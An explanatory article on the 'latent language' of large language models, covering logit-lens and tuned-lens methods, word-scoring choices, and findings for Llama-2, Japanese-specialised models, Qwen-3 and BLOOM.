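# Latent languages in large language models: what the intermediate layers show, with evidence from Japanese-specific models

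## What is a latent language?

A large language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. It works through a series of steps called layers, and researchers can convert its state after any layer into words. The language that dominates these words in the intermediate layers is the model's latent language. It often differs from the languages of both the prompt and the answer.

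Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give a simple example from Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Their prompt paired four French words with their Chinese translations ("vertu" with 德, "siège" with 座, "neige" with 雪 and "montagne" with 山), then gave a fifth French word, "fleur", and left the Chinese blank. Llama-2 correctly filled in 花. But when the researchers converted the middle layers into words, they got the English word "flower", although neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English. The Chinese word replaced it only near the final layers.

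### From tokens to a prediction

Llama-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its input text is first split into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, some of them whole words and others fragments. A Chinese or Japanese character without its own entry is represented by several tokens, one for each byte. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, give the example of the Chinese word 准备 ("preparation"), where the model's first step towards the answer is a token for a single byte of the first character. The flower prompt avoids this complication because both 花 and "flower" are single tokens in Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues picked their Chinese words for that property.

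For each token the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smallest Llama-2 the list has 4,096 numbers, and the model has 32 layers. The vector is the starting value of the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer. Every layer computes a change to the hidden state and adds it on:

h(i, j) = h(i, j − 1) + fⱼ( h(1, j − 1), …, h(i, j − 1) )

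Here h(i, j) is the hidden state at position i after layer j, and fⱼ is the function that layer j computes. The change at position i can depend on the hidden states at positions up to and including i, but not on later ones.

The function fⱼ has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both in detail. In the flower prompt, the last position holds only the opening quotation mark before the missing Chinese word. Attention must therefore bring in the information needed for the translation, namely that the word to translate is "fleur" and that the other pairs ran from French to Chinese.

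After the last layer, the unembedding step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, each proportional to e raised to the token's score. For instance, if 花 scores two points more than "flower", it is about seven times as probable. The program then uses these probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

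A model normally applies the unembedding once, after the last layer. But a hidden state has the same length after every layer, so researchers can also apply the unembedding earlier, a technique known as the logit lens. There is some reason to expect a sensible result, because each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives. The final hidden state is therefore a sum, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that one can split the final scores into the contributions of individual parts of the model. An intermediate hidden state is the total so far, so applying the unembedding to it gives the prediction the model would have made if the remaining layers had added nothing.

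### What the term claims

Finding the latent language for the flower prompt means comparing the probabilities of "flower" and 花 at each layer. Wendler and colleagues define the probability of "flower" as the probability of English at that layer, and the probability of 花 as the probability of Chinese. If one language is clearly more probable at an intermediate layer, it is the latent language there. The two probabilities need not add up to one, since the other 31,998 tokens also have some probability. In the early layers both can be close to zero, and then it makes little sense to speak of a latent language.

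The term therefore describes a model on a given kind of prompt at a given depth. "The latent language of Llama-2 is English" is shorthand for a pattern over many prompts and a range of layers. The definition also allows a model to have more than one latent language, and Zhong and colleagues use the plural for models in which words of two languages have noticeable probability in the intermediate layers.

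A much stronger claim was circulating before anyone had measured this. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news report that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". The flower example fits that description, but it also fits others. Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers encode the concept of a flower in a "concept space" largely independent of any one language. On this account, the concept lies closer to the token "flower" than to 花 because the model saw far more English than Chinese in training. "Flower" therefore ranks first when the hidden state is decoded into words, even if the model never translated "fleur" into English.

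This is why researchers tend to put "think" in quotation marks. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) define the verb narrowly in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, an earlier preprint on Japanese models. They say a model "thinks" in a language if its intermediate layers, once converted into words, show higher probabilities for that language. This definition does not assume inner speech or that the later layers use the English word.

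Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, treat the latent language, even in the narrow sense, as something researchers can infer but not observe directly, so every method gives an estimate. They applied several methods to the same hidden states and got different languages. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, similarly treats logit-lens readings as a "decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence". In the earlier example, "flower" was the easiest word to decode from the middle of Llama-2, but this does not show whether the model would still have arrived at 花 without whatever made "flower" decodable. Testing that requires an experiment that changes the hidden states and measures the effect on the output.

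### Latent language and written reasoning

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, but the language of that text is a separate matter from the latent language. Written reasoning is output, so anyone with access to it can see whether it is in Japanese. Researchers can only see the latent language by decoding the intermediate layers. A model can have a latent language without writing any reasoning, as in the flower case, where Llama-2 answered 花 directly.

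Once a model has written a sentence of reasoning, that sentence becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. The decoded word "flower", by contrast, is only the researcher's reading of a hidden state. The hidden state goes on to the next layer, but the decoded word never enters the text.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) had to measure the language a model writes separately from the language its intermediate layers use. He trained a model to write its reasoning in Japanese and checked the output for hiragana, a script that Japanese uses and Chinese does not. Because that test covers only the written text, he used the logit lens to examine whether the training had also changed the intermediate layers.

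*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a model's latent language can differ from the language it writes in. The researchers gave mathematics problems in eleven languages, including Japanese, to reasoning models derived from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and steered the written reasoning into the language of each problem. They then cut the reasoning short and had the models answer. On grade-school problems in several well-resourced languages, a model got roughly a fifth right with no written reasoning, so some of the work must happen in the hidden states. The correct answer also became more prominent from layer to layer in much the same way across languages, broadly following the English pattern whatever language the reasoning text was in.

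The written text still matters. Liu and colleagues found that early correct answers largely disappeared on competition-level problems. The language of the text can matter too. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the researchers took reasoning that a model had written in Swahili or Telugu and inserted it into prompts in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher when they first translated the reasoning into English, even though the content stayed the same.

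### Three ways to a model that handles Japanese

Japanese is a useful test case because developers have built Japanese models in quite different ways and have published enough about the training text to compare the models. Zhong and colleagues group them by how developers trained them on Japanese.

An English-centric model such as Meta's Llama-2 learns Japanese as a by-product. English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Japanese about 0.1%. In a corpus of two trillion tokens, that is still about two billion tokens of Japanese, enough to learn a good deal. But the model will have learned most of its facts and skills from English text, and reusing them is the efficient way to answer a Japanese question. We would therefore expect English to appear in the intermediate layers and Japanese only in the later ones.

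Other developers take a finished English-centric model and continue its next-token training, now mostly on Japanese text. This is called continued pretraining, and the standard example is Swallow, a Japanese model built on Llama-2. The latent language of such a model is harder to predict. The extra training could leave the middle layers mostly unchanged and mainly improve the final conversion into Japanese, in which case the latent language would still be English. It could also change the middle layers so that Japanese appears there. A mixture of the two seems the natural guess, because the model starts with everything it learned in English and there is no particular reason for the extra training to remove it.

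The most expensive option is to train a balanced bilingual model from scratch on roughly equal amounts of English and Japanese, as the LLM-jp project in Japan has done. If the latent language reflects the training data, Japanese prompts should produce Japanese in the intermediate layers, with little English. Such a model might instead develop a concept space that does not strongly favour either language, in which case the language of the decoded words would depend on the prompt or the task.

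*What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, published in *AAMT Journal*, concludes that the training corpus is the main factor in which latent language a model shows. This is plausible, but comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus. Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp also differ in their vocabularies and in how much text they were trained on in total, and either difference could affect which words are easy to decode.

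### Why it matters

The most common worry is bias. If a model processes Japanese through intermediate states that lean towards English, English habits may carry over into its Japanese. Wendler and colleagues mention possible effects on vocabulary, grammar and metaphor, and less obvious ones on emotional stance and reasoning about time. Factual answers could also be affected. For example, a Japanese user who asks about "our country" means Japan, but the model might answer about the United States.

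The effect on performance is less clear. English-centric models do worse in other languages, and Zhong and colleagues partly attribute this to the models' reliance on English as a latent language. But that reliance may also help. Wendler and colleagues note that explicitly translating a question into English, answering it there and translating the answer back often improves results. If something similar happens inside the model, it may explain how a model trained on so little Japanese can handle the language at all. Removing the reliance on English could then make the model worse, at least until it had been trained on far more Japanese.

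Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, also found a default English signal in the intermediate layers of three models released after 2023, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 families. But Bayazit and colleagues saw a weaker pull towards English in some models with broader multilingual training, which suggests that the choice of training text matters.

Better scores on Japanese tests show that a model's output has improved, but not whether the model now processes Japanese differently or has become better at putting English-leaning states into Japanese, because both could produce the same sentence. The difference matters in practice to anyone who funds or builds a national-language model partly to get away from English assumptions, and they can look for it in the intermediate layers.

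## How are words read out of an intermediate layer?

Most studies of latent language use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2, "Interpreting GPT: the logit lens". As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, nostalgebraist decoded GPT-2 layer by layer and found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. The method requires no extra training, but it requires access to the model's weights and hidden states, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models.

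### The calculation

Applying the logit lens to one layer takes four steps:

1. Take the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of the answer.
2. Apply the final normalisation, a rescaling that the model always performs just before unembedding. In Llama-2 it divides the vector by the root mean square of its numbers and then multiplies each number by a fixed weight from training.
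3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary.
4. Apply softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

In one line, the probability of token t at layer j is:

P(t | layer j) = softmax( U · Norm( h(n, j) ) )ₜ

Here n is the last position of the prompt, h(n, j) is the hidden state at that position after layer j, U is the unembedding matrix, and the subscript t denotes the entry for token t. If j is the last layer, the formula gives the model's ordinary output.

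The normalisation step can greatly change the probabilities. Doubling the length of a vector doubles every score, so a two-point lead becomes a four-point lead, and a token that was about seven times as probable as its rival becomes about 55 times as probable. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), which examines the multilingual model Aya-23, decodes the hidden state before normalisation, unlike studies that include the step. Probabilities from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model and layer.

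*What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?* gives an example in which a Japanese prompt asks a 40-layer model for the first-person pronoun. After layer 27, the logit lens gives "I" a probability of 0.997, "me" 0.002 and 私, the Japanese word for "I", 0.0004. The scores for "I" and 私 differ by only about eight points, but softmax makes "I" about 2,700 times as probable. A probability near one therefore doesn't mean that the hidden state contains nothing Japanese.

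The logit lens also misses some of what a hidden state contains. It scores each token by how well the hidden state lines up with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Wendler and colleagues point out that any part of the hidden state at right angles to these rows has no effect on the scores. Later layers can still use that part, for instance as a record of which language the answer should be in.

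A more basic problem is that training adjusts only the last hidden state for unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found that in two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next one. In a third, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did. This bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If the lens favoured mostly English tokens in some model, it would show English in that model's middle layers whatever the prompt.

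Words read out of early layers are the least reliable. *The Latin Substrate* uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers, where the decoded fragments are legible.

### From tokens to languages

The formula gives probabilities for tokens, but a token often belongs to more than one language. Wendler and colleagues give the example of "an", which is common in English, French and German. They therefore use prompts with one obvious answer and look only at the versions of that answer in different languages.

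They used three kinds of prompt. The first is the translation task from the flower example. The second is a repetition task, in which the prompt contains several words, each written twice, and the model has to repeat the last one. The third is a cloze task, in which the model supplies a word missing from a sentence, such as "A '___' is used to play sports like soccer and basketball." GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and the researchers had them machine-translated. The non-English versions are especially useful for finding a latent language because the whole prompt is in one language, so any English in the intermediate layers can't have been copied from it.

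With single-token answers such as "flower" and 花, it is enough to read off two probabilities. But only 43% of the German words and 13% of the Russian words that Wendler and colleagues used were single tokens, so they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word:

P(language) = Σ P(t | layer j), summed over every token t that can begin the answer in that language

For "flower", the sum covers "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a leading space. For 花, it covers the character's own token and the token for the first byte of its encoding.

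This first-token score can only overestimate the probability of the word. The token "fl" counts towards "flower" even if the model was about to write "flag". It could also begin the French word "fleur", which would be a serious problem if French were one of the languages being compared. Wendler and colleagues therefore discarded words that shared a starting token with their English translation, such as French "photographier" and English "photograph".

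Since the language values need not add up to one, Bayazit and colleagues divide each value by the total when they need a proper distribution over languages. If English has a probability of 0.02 at some layer and Japanese 0.01, this division gives English 67%. That looks like a clear preference, although 97% of the original probability went to neither answer, so the unscaled values are worth checking too. Wendler and colleagues also report the entropy of the whole distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. With 32,000 tokens, the entropy can be at most about 15 bits, and a value close to that means the lens output favors no particular word.

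Fixing the answer in advance can miss valid synonyms. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Other researchers don't fix an answer. *LinguaMap* (2026) takes the most likely token at each position of a generated text, joins the tokens into whole words and runs a language identifier on them. This avoids guessing the language from word fragments, but it ignores all but the top token at each position.

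Qian and Scherrer instead add up the probability of all tokens in a given script, or of all characters that only one of two closely related languages uses. One could do the same for Japanese with its two phonetic scripts, hiragana and katakana, but this would miss the many common nouns written entirely in kanji, characters of Chinese origin.

### Scoring whole words

Zhong and colleagues introduced a score for the whole word, because Japanese words often take several tokens and the first one may reveal little. The model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, first divides the correct answer into pieces. The researchers apply the logit lens at the end of the prompt and record the probability of the first piece, p₁. They then add that piece to the prompt, whatever the model would have chosen itself, and use the lens on the same layer at the new last position to get p₂. After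 repeating this for every piece, they multiply the results:

P(word | layer j) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The choice of score can reverse the conclusion. In a made-up example, a Japanese answer has two tokens. At some layer the first has a probability of 0.50, and the second has a probability of 0.70 given the first. The English translation is a single token with a probability of 0.40. The Japanese answer scores higher than the English one if only its first token is counted, but lower if its two probabilities are multiplied, which gives 0.35.

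| Score (invented numbers) | Japanese | English | Latent language |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece only | 0.50 | 0.40 | Japanese |
| Whole word | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.40 | English |
| Whole word, averaged over pieces | √0.35 ≈ 0.59 | 0.40 | Japanese |

The hidden state at the end of the prompt is identical in all three rows. English has the higher whole-word score here only because the Japanese word has a second piece. Multiplying by another probability cannot raise the score, so languages whose words split into more pieces are at a disadvantage.

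The last row uses a geometric mean, one way to correct for this. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, also correct for length. They use a score based on Zhong and colleagues' to compare multiple-choice answers in the prompt's language with their English translations. These answers can be whole phrases, and without a correction a long one would score close to zero in any language.

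Averaging has its own problem, because the pieces are not equally informative about the latent language. Only the first probability comes from the original prompt alone. The second is measured after the model has seen the beginning of a Japanese word, and even a model that had strongly favoured English would probably finish that word. The 0.70 in the example therefore mostly shows how predictable the ending is. Including a long, predictable ending in the average can make Japanese look stronger than it was at the first piece, where the model had to choose a language.

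The plain product doesn't have that fault, since a predictable ending multiplies the first probability by a number close to one and leaves it almost unchanged. But it can underestimate a word's probability, because Zhong and colleagues follow only the tokenizer's way of splitting the word, and a model could sometimes produce the same text from different pieces. So for a given layer, the first-token score is if anything too high and the whole-word score too low. When both scores favour the same language, it matters little which one is used.

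If Japanese words split into more tokens than their English translations, whole-word scoring makes Japanese harder to detect. A clear lead for Japanese is then fairly strong evidence, but a narrow lead for English might only reflect how the words split.

### Shared characters and single bytes

Japanese creates a further difficulty because many kanji look exactly the same as the corresponding Chinese characters, so decoding one from an intermediate layer doesn't show which language it belongs to. For instance, 私, in the pronoun example, is also a Chinese character meaning "private". It counts as Japanese there only because the correct answer is the word for "I", which is 我 in Chinese.

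To tell Japanese and Chinese apart, Zhong and colleagues used a database that compares Japanese kanji vocabulary with Chinese. They picked words with the same meaning but different written forms, preferring two-character words because a single character often has no clearly defined meaning. They used GPT-4 to translate the words into English and French, then checked the translations. They ended up with 166 sets of matching words.

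The Japanese and Chinese words in a pair can share a character. One published example is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, both meaning "principle". If a tokenizer splits these words into single characters, the first token is 原 in both languages, and a first-token score can't distinguish them. The whole-word score can, but only through the second character, because p₁ is the same for both words. The probabilities of 則 and 则 are calculated with 原 already in the input, so they show which character is more likely to follow it. This helps to tell Japanese from Chinese, but it is weaker evidence of which language was more probable at that layer before the answer began.

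Choosing words this way also makes the sample less typical, because it leaves out words that are identical in Japanese and simplified Chinese, such as 文化 ("culture"), which are a large part of everyday vocabulary. The restriction is hard to avoid, since such words can't show which of the two languages is dominant in a layer. Shared characters may still contribute to the Japanese that appears when these models translate into Chinese.

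The second difficulty is that some characters have no token of their own, so the model has to write them one byte at a time. Computers normally store text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses three bytes for most Chinese and Japanese characters.

In the "preparation" example from Zhong and colleagues, the first byte of the Chinese answer 准备 is 0xE5 (229 in decimal). Two more bytes must follow, each with 64 possible values, so 0xE5 can begin up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 different code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. All 4,096, including the one for 原 in 原則, are in the range that Chinese and Japanese share. Decoding 0xE5 therefore identifies neither the word nor the language, but it does suggest that the model is about to write a Chinese character or a kanji.

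The byte can still help to decide between two words chosen in advance. The Japanese word for "preparation", 準備, starts with the byte 0xE6, so 0xE5 is evidence for the Chinese word over the Japanese one. English fragments can be ambiguous too, though less so. For this prompt, Llama-2's middle layers show the fragment "prepar", which could begin the Spanish word "preparación" as well as the English "preparation".

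Scoring the whole word removes the ambiguity of the first byte by including all the other bytes, but it also means multiplying more probabilities together. A two-character word with neither character in the vocabulary takes six pieces. Even if each piece had a probability of 0.9, the word would score only 0.53.

How often this happens depends on the model. In their 2024 preprint, Zhong and colleagues compared versions of Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each. The vocabularies were much less alike:

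| Model | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 32,000 |
| Swallow | 43,176 |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | 96,867 |

A larger vocabulary has room for more whole Japanese words, so 音楽 ("music") might be one token in one model and several in another. Its score would then be a single probability in the first model and a product of several probabilities in the second. If Japanese scores higher in the middle layers of LLM-jp than in those of Llama-2, part of the difference could come from how the tokenizers split the words rather than how the models process them.

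The final layer offers a partial check, because the word splits into the same pieces there. If a model gives the Japanese answer a high whole-word score at the final layer but a score near zero in the middle layers, the number of pieces can't fully explain the low score. It might still contribute, since the word's later pieces may be easy to predict at the final layer but hard to decode in earlier layers.

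### Why not correct the lens?

According to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software, the logit lens can fail because the vectors that represent a given piece of information may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. The unembedding matrix fits the last layer's representation, so it can decode an earlier layer's vectors incorrectly.

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to correct for this. They leave the model itself unchanged and fit a separate correction for each layer:

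TunedLensⱼ(h) = LogitLens( Aⱼh + bⱼ )

The matrix Aⱼ can rotate and stretch the hidden state, and the vector bⱼ shifts it. At the start of training, they leave the hidden state unchanged, which gives the ordinary logit lens. Training then adjusts Aⱼ and bⱼ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

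The shift alone addresses one weakness of the logit lens, which omits whatever the remaining layers would add, even if they add much the same vector for every text. For example, if a model's late layers always lowered the scores of common English words, the logit lens would omit this adjustment and show too much English in the middle layers.

The tuned lens is clearly better than the logit lens by the usual standards. Belrose and colleagues tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that it predicted the next token more accurately, with much less bias towards particular tokens. On their example text, the tuned lens produced interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the logit lens did not. Removing the directions in the hidden states that most affected the tuned lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output, so the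 lens relies at least partly on information that the model itself uses.

Wendler and colleagues nevertheless avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, which they said would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. In the flower prompt, that output is 花. If a middle layer decodes to "flower", training treats the English word as an error and adjusts the lens's correction to produce 花 instead. The hidden state may well contain enough information for this, since the examples in the prompt already show that the answer should be in Chinese. The tuned lens could then show Chinese at a layer where the logit lens shows English. Bayazit and colleagues later found this kind of shift towards the task's language.

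A tuned lens that showed 花 at that layer would correctly indicate that a fairly simple transformation can already recover the answer from the hidden state. But it wouldn't show whether the hidden state resembled "flower" or 花 before the transformation, and identifying the latent language depends on that resemblance. The logit lens measures it more directly, but misreads layers that arrange information differently from the last one. Zhong and colleagues also used the logit lens for the Japanese models, so their results depend on the middle layers being similar enough to the last for the unembedding to decode them correctly.

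## Does an English-centric model pass through English?

When researchers decode Llama-2's middle layers with the logit lens, they usually find English, even if neither the prompt nor the answer contains any. Wendler and colleagues found this for nearly every combination of task, language and model size they tried. They did not conclude that Llama-2 translates everything into English, because the same hidden states seemed to hold much information besides the English word.

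The researchers tested Llama-2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. Its training text is almost 90% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. To build the word lists, they searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, that have a single-token English translation, and translated them into the other languages. After removing unsuitable words, they had 139 in Chinese, 104 in German, 56 in French and 115 in Russian.

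### English in the middle, the target language at the end

On the translation and cloze tasks with Chinese answers, all three models show the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English counterpart has noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rises sharply. It then declines while that of the Chinese word rises, slowly at first and then sharply in the last five layers. Answers in German, French and Russian follow the same order.

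The lens shows no sign of the source word's language. When Llama-2 translates from German into Chinese, the probability of the German word stays at zero throughout, so the lens is not just picking up a word from the prompt.

Wendler and colleagues looked most closely at the 70-billion-parameter model translating into Chinese, and divided its layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
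|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is equivalent to spreading the lens's probability evenly over about 16,000 tokens, or about half of Llama-2's vocabulary, so in the first phase practically no word stands out. One or two bits are equivalent to an even split between two or four tokens. At the middle of the model, the probability therefore becomes abruptly concentrated on a few tokens, and the most probable is usually the English version of the right answer.

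To see more of the vocabulary than two probabilities per layer can show, the researchers drew a two-dimensional map of German-to-Chinese translation. They placed a hidden state close to an answer token if the lens gave that token a high probability. The English answers formed one cluster and the Chinese answers another. Across the layers, the hidden states moved through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. So English words in general seem to become more probable in the middle layers, including words that would be wrong answers to the prompt.

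### How much of the hidden state is about the next word?

The third column of the table, token energy, shows how closely a hidden state lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix as a whole. The calculation uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle:

E(h) = √( average of cos²(h, u) ÷ average of cos²(u, u′) )

Here h is the hidden state, the first average is over all 32,000 rows u, and the second is over all pairs of rows. A typical row would have a token energy of about 100%. At a token energy of 20%, the hidden state's cosines with the rows are, on this kind of average, a fifth as large as the rows' cosines with one another. Most of the vector then points in directions that have little effect on the scores.

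The lens can give "flower" a high probability even when little of the hidden state bears on the next token, because the vectors are long. In the largest model, the normalised hidden state has a length of about 90 and an average unembedding row has a length of 1.52, so a token's score is roughly 137 times the cosine between them. If a hidden state has a cosine of 0.1 with "flower" and 0 with every other token, "flower" leads all the others by nearly 14 points and gets a probability of about 97%, although the token energy is close to zero. A slight alignment with one English word is therefore enough to make the lens output look almost entirely English.

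Token energy stays near 20% until about layer 70. It hardly changes when English appears around layer 41, and rises only when Chinese takes over. Wendler and colleagues explain the rise as the model discarding information that is no longer needed. In the middle layers, the hidden state has to carry the context and the language the answer should be in, for later layers to use. Once the model has selected 花, only the next token matters, so a larger share of the vector can point towards the unembedding rows.

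### Translation or concepts?

One way to read these results is that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "flower", works with the English word, and translates the result into Chinese in the last layers. Researchers call English a pivot language in this role.

Wendler and colleagues proposed the concept space as an alternative. In their account, the first phase builds a representation of the input, for instance by joining tokens that belong to one word. The second phase represents the concept the answer should express, and the third turns that concept into a word of the target language. English tokens lead in the second phase only because the concept lies nearer to them.

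They illustrate this with a three-dimensional sketch whose axes stand for language, the concept and everything else. In an invented example, the row for "flower" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and the row for 花 is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The English word is on the negative side of the language axis and has the larger concept component.

| Invented hidden state | Language | Concept | Everything else | Cosine with "flower" | Cosine with 花 |
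|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle layers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Last layer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle state is exactly neutral on the language axis but closer to "flower". With vectors as long as Llama-2's, that difference of 0.1 would again be nearly 14 points. So the logit lens could give English an overwhelming probability even if the model had not translated anything.

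Wendler and colleagues prefer this account because token energy is low. If the middle layers held the output vector for "flower", token energy would be near 100%. The observed 20% is hard to reconcile with a model that produces a finished English word halfway through and starts again from there.

It is less clear that this evidence rules out translation in a looser sense. A model that did pivot through English would still have to store the information that the answer should be in Chinese, which would also lower the token energy. The value is about the same in the first 40 layers, where the lens finds no word, so a low value isn't specific to concepts. Wendler and colleagues say that English could still count as a pivot in a semantic sense. To choose between the two accounts, researchers need to change the hidden states and observe what the model then writes.

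### The exception: repeating a Chinese word

When Llama-2 only has to repeat a Chinese word, English does not clearly come first, because the probability of the Chinese word rises alongside that of the English word, or even faster. When the repeated word is German, French or Russian, English still comes first, although the target language appears earlier than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that even copying may pass through the concept space, because the model must first identify the task as copying.

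They explain the Chinese exception by tokenisation. All the Chinese words are single tokens, while many words in the other languages are not, and the detour through English seems smaller where a language has tokens of its own. But they also ran the 7-billion-parameter model on Estonian, and the result doesn't fit:

| Language | Words | Single tokens | Middle layers on the repetition task |
|---|---|---|---|
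| Chinese | 139 | 100% | Chinese rises with English or faster |
| French | 56 | 55% | English first |
| German | 104 | 43% | English first |
| Russian | 115 | 13% | English first |
| Estonian | 99 | 1% | Estonian above English |

Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, so on the tokenisation account Estonian should have shown the longest detour through English. Instead it behaved most like Chinese. The translation and cloze tasks also count against this account, because they use single-token Chinese words too and still show a clear English phase.

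Perhaps the task matters more. In word repetition, the answer is already in the prompt, and attention could carry it to the last position without much processing. This would explain the results for Chinese and Estonian, but not for German, where English leads. The five languages differ in script, vocabulary and amount of training text, so there are too many possible causes to pick one. Still, the exception shows that the English phase depends partly on the task, so a result from word repetition may not carry over to tasks where the model must work out the answer.

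### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Wendler and colleagues repeated the Chinese tests on Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family, and got consistent results. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build a language model for Southeast Asia, found the same order. On a Chinese cloze task, its two 7-billion-parameter models showed almost no English or Chinese below layer 20, mostly English around layer 24 and increasingly Chinese after that. This pattern held at successive points during training. English was generally weaker in the model trained on multilingual text than in the one trained only on parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations.

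Qian and Scherrer located the two transitions by copying hidden states between prompts instead of decoding them. In their three newer models, English took effect 41% to 56% of the way through the layers, and the target language took effect at 71% to 88%. The largest Llama-2 model makes the transitions at similar depths, about 51% and 89%, but the methods differ too much for a close comparison.

They also applied the logit lens to one of the models, Gemma 3. On prompts to translate from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words had a combined probability of 0.47 at layer 22 of 34 and only 0.03 by layer 33. Since the source text was English, some of that probability may have come from the prompt.

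*LinguaMap*, from January 2026, reports less uniform results. The researchers investigated why multilingual models often answer correctly but in the wrong language. They tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and BLOOM-7.1B, an older multilingual model. The prompts were exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers ran a language identifier on the words decoded at each layer and averaged its probabilities over the whole text.

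In Qwen-3-32B, English led from the early layers until layer 55, and the target language rose only then. In the smaller Qwen model, English led in almost every layer, and only French partly recovered near the end. In Llama-2, by contrast, no language stands out in the first half of the layers. This difference might come from the method. A language identifier has to classify the top token even if that token is barely more probable than thousands of others, whereas Wendler and colleagues would record a probability near zero.

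A bigger problem is that Qwen-3-32B often answered in English. When the entire exam prompt was in Spanish, it answered in Spanish only 0.3% of the time, and for Japanese the figure was 52%. English in the middle layers is less surprising if the model is about to write English. With the flower prompt, by contrast, the model went on to write Chinese. *LinguaMap* also leaves Chinese out of the comparison, although Jinnai found many Chinese tokens when he decoded Qwen-3's layers. The results therefore show that English beat the target language, but not that it beat every other language.

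BLOOM had no English phase. With prompts entirely in one language, the probability of English stayed below 0.1 in every layer. The probabilities of Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were between 0.4 and 1 in the first ten layers, fell in the middle layers and recovered after layer 20. The early values need some caution, because Belrose and colleagues had found that the logit lens often returns the input token when applied to a BLOOM model, but this would not explain the absence of English in the middle layers. The English phase seems to be a feature of some multilingual models and not a general requirement for handling several languages. The readings for BLOOM, like those for Qwen-3 and Llama-2, come from the logit lens, which Bayazit and colleagues compared with other probes.

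### Which layers control the output language?

*LinguaMap* takes layer 55 as the start of language-specific processing in Qwen-3-32B because the target language first overtakes English there and hidden states for the same question in different languages begin to move apart. The paper then tests whether training only the final layers can correct the output language. The training used 2,500 business questions with worked reasoning and updated just the last layer of BLOOM and the last two of Qwen-3-32B (the appendix gives three).

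The effect on Japanese was large. The table shows Qwen-3-32B's results on school mathematics problems in Japanese with English instructions:

| Layers trained | Written in Japanese | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 54% |
| Last layers only | 100% | 83% |
| All layers | 90% | 87% |
| Random selection | 100% | 0% |

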